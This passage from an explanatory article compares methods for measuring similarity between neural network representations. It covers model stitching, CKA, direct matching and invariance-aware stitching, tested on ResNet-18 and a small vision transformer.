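Clusters are enough for stitching to succeed, because a linear map can send the centre of each cluster to a point that the receiver assigns to the desired class. When Smith and colleagues spread out the random clusters until they overlapped, accuracy fell. Successful stitching therefore shows that the sender separates the classes, but not that it uses the same features as the receiver. Failure is also hard to interpret, because training may not have found a suitable map.

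CKA has a version of the same problem, although Smith and colleagues did not test it. Suppose each digit in a set of images has its own background colour, such as green for 7 and red for 8. A network that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape may both map the images to ten tight, evenly spaced clusters. Their Gram matrices would then be nearly identical, and CKA close to 1. The remedy is to use inputs in which the colour no longer matches the digit. *ReSi*'s shortcut test does this by adding random shortcuts to the test data, which helps explain why CKA separated the ResNet18 networks so well.

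### Stitching without the trained shortcut

Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the stitching layer by direct matching instead. This method fits the layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations for the same inputs as closely as possible, without optimising the final output. When a network stitched this way was accurate, the receiver mostly got normal activations. Direct matching is worse than CKA at finding corresponding layers. Between separately trained ResNet-18 networks, its accuracy score picked the right layer in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for CKA.

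It did better on the tests Ding and colleagues designed. The table gives average rank correlations with differences in probe accuracy for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on three image datasets. The averages count one non-significant result for Procrustes distance as zero.

| Measure | Small principal components deleted (sensitivity) | Different depths and seeds (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
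| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Stitching with direct matching | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Stitching has part of this advantage because its score is itself an accuracy, and the tests use accuracy as the standard. The other measures' results are still informative. CKA again did worse when the difference lay in low-variance directions, and Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, did worst on specificity.

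Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, object that direct matching can be too strict, since it also penalises mismatches in directions that the receiver's later layers never use. They keep the trained stitching layer but change the images it learns from:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the stitching point are almost the same as for the image. The result usually looks nothing like the original.
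2. Train the stitching layer on these substitutes, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the two networks rely on the same features, the receiver will also respond to the substitute as it does to the original, and the stitching layer will learn a map that works on real images. If the sender relies on colour and the receiver on shape, a substitute can have the right colour but no digit. The receiver's response to it will then be wrong for the original image, and stitched accuracy on real images will drop.

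With this change, networks trained to use different cues no longer appeared interchangeable. Networks trained to withstand adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause errors) also appeared less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. The experiments used only ResNet-18 classifiers on two ten-class image datasets, and generating a substitute for every training image further slows a method that is already much slower than CKA.
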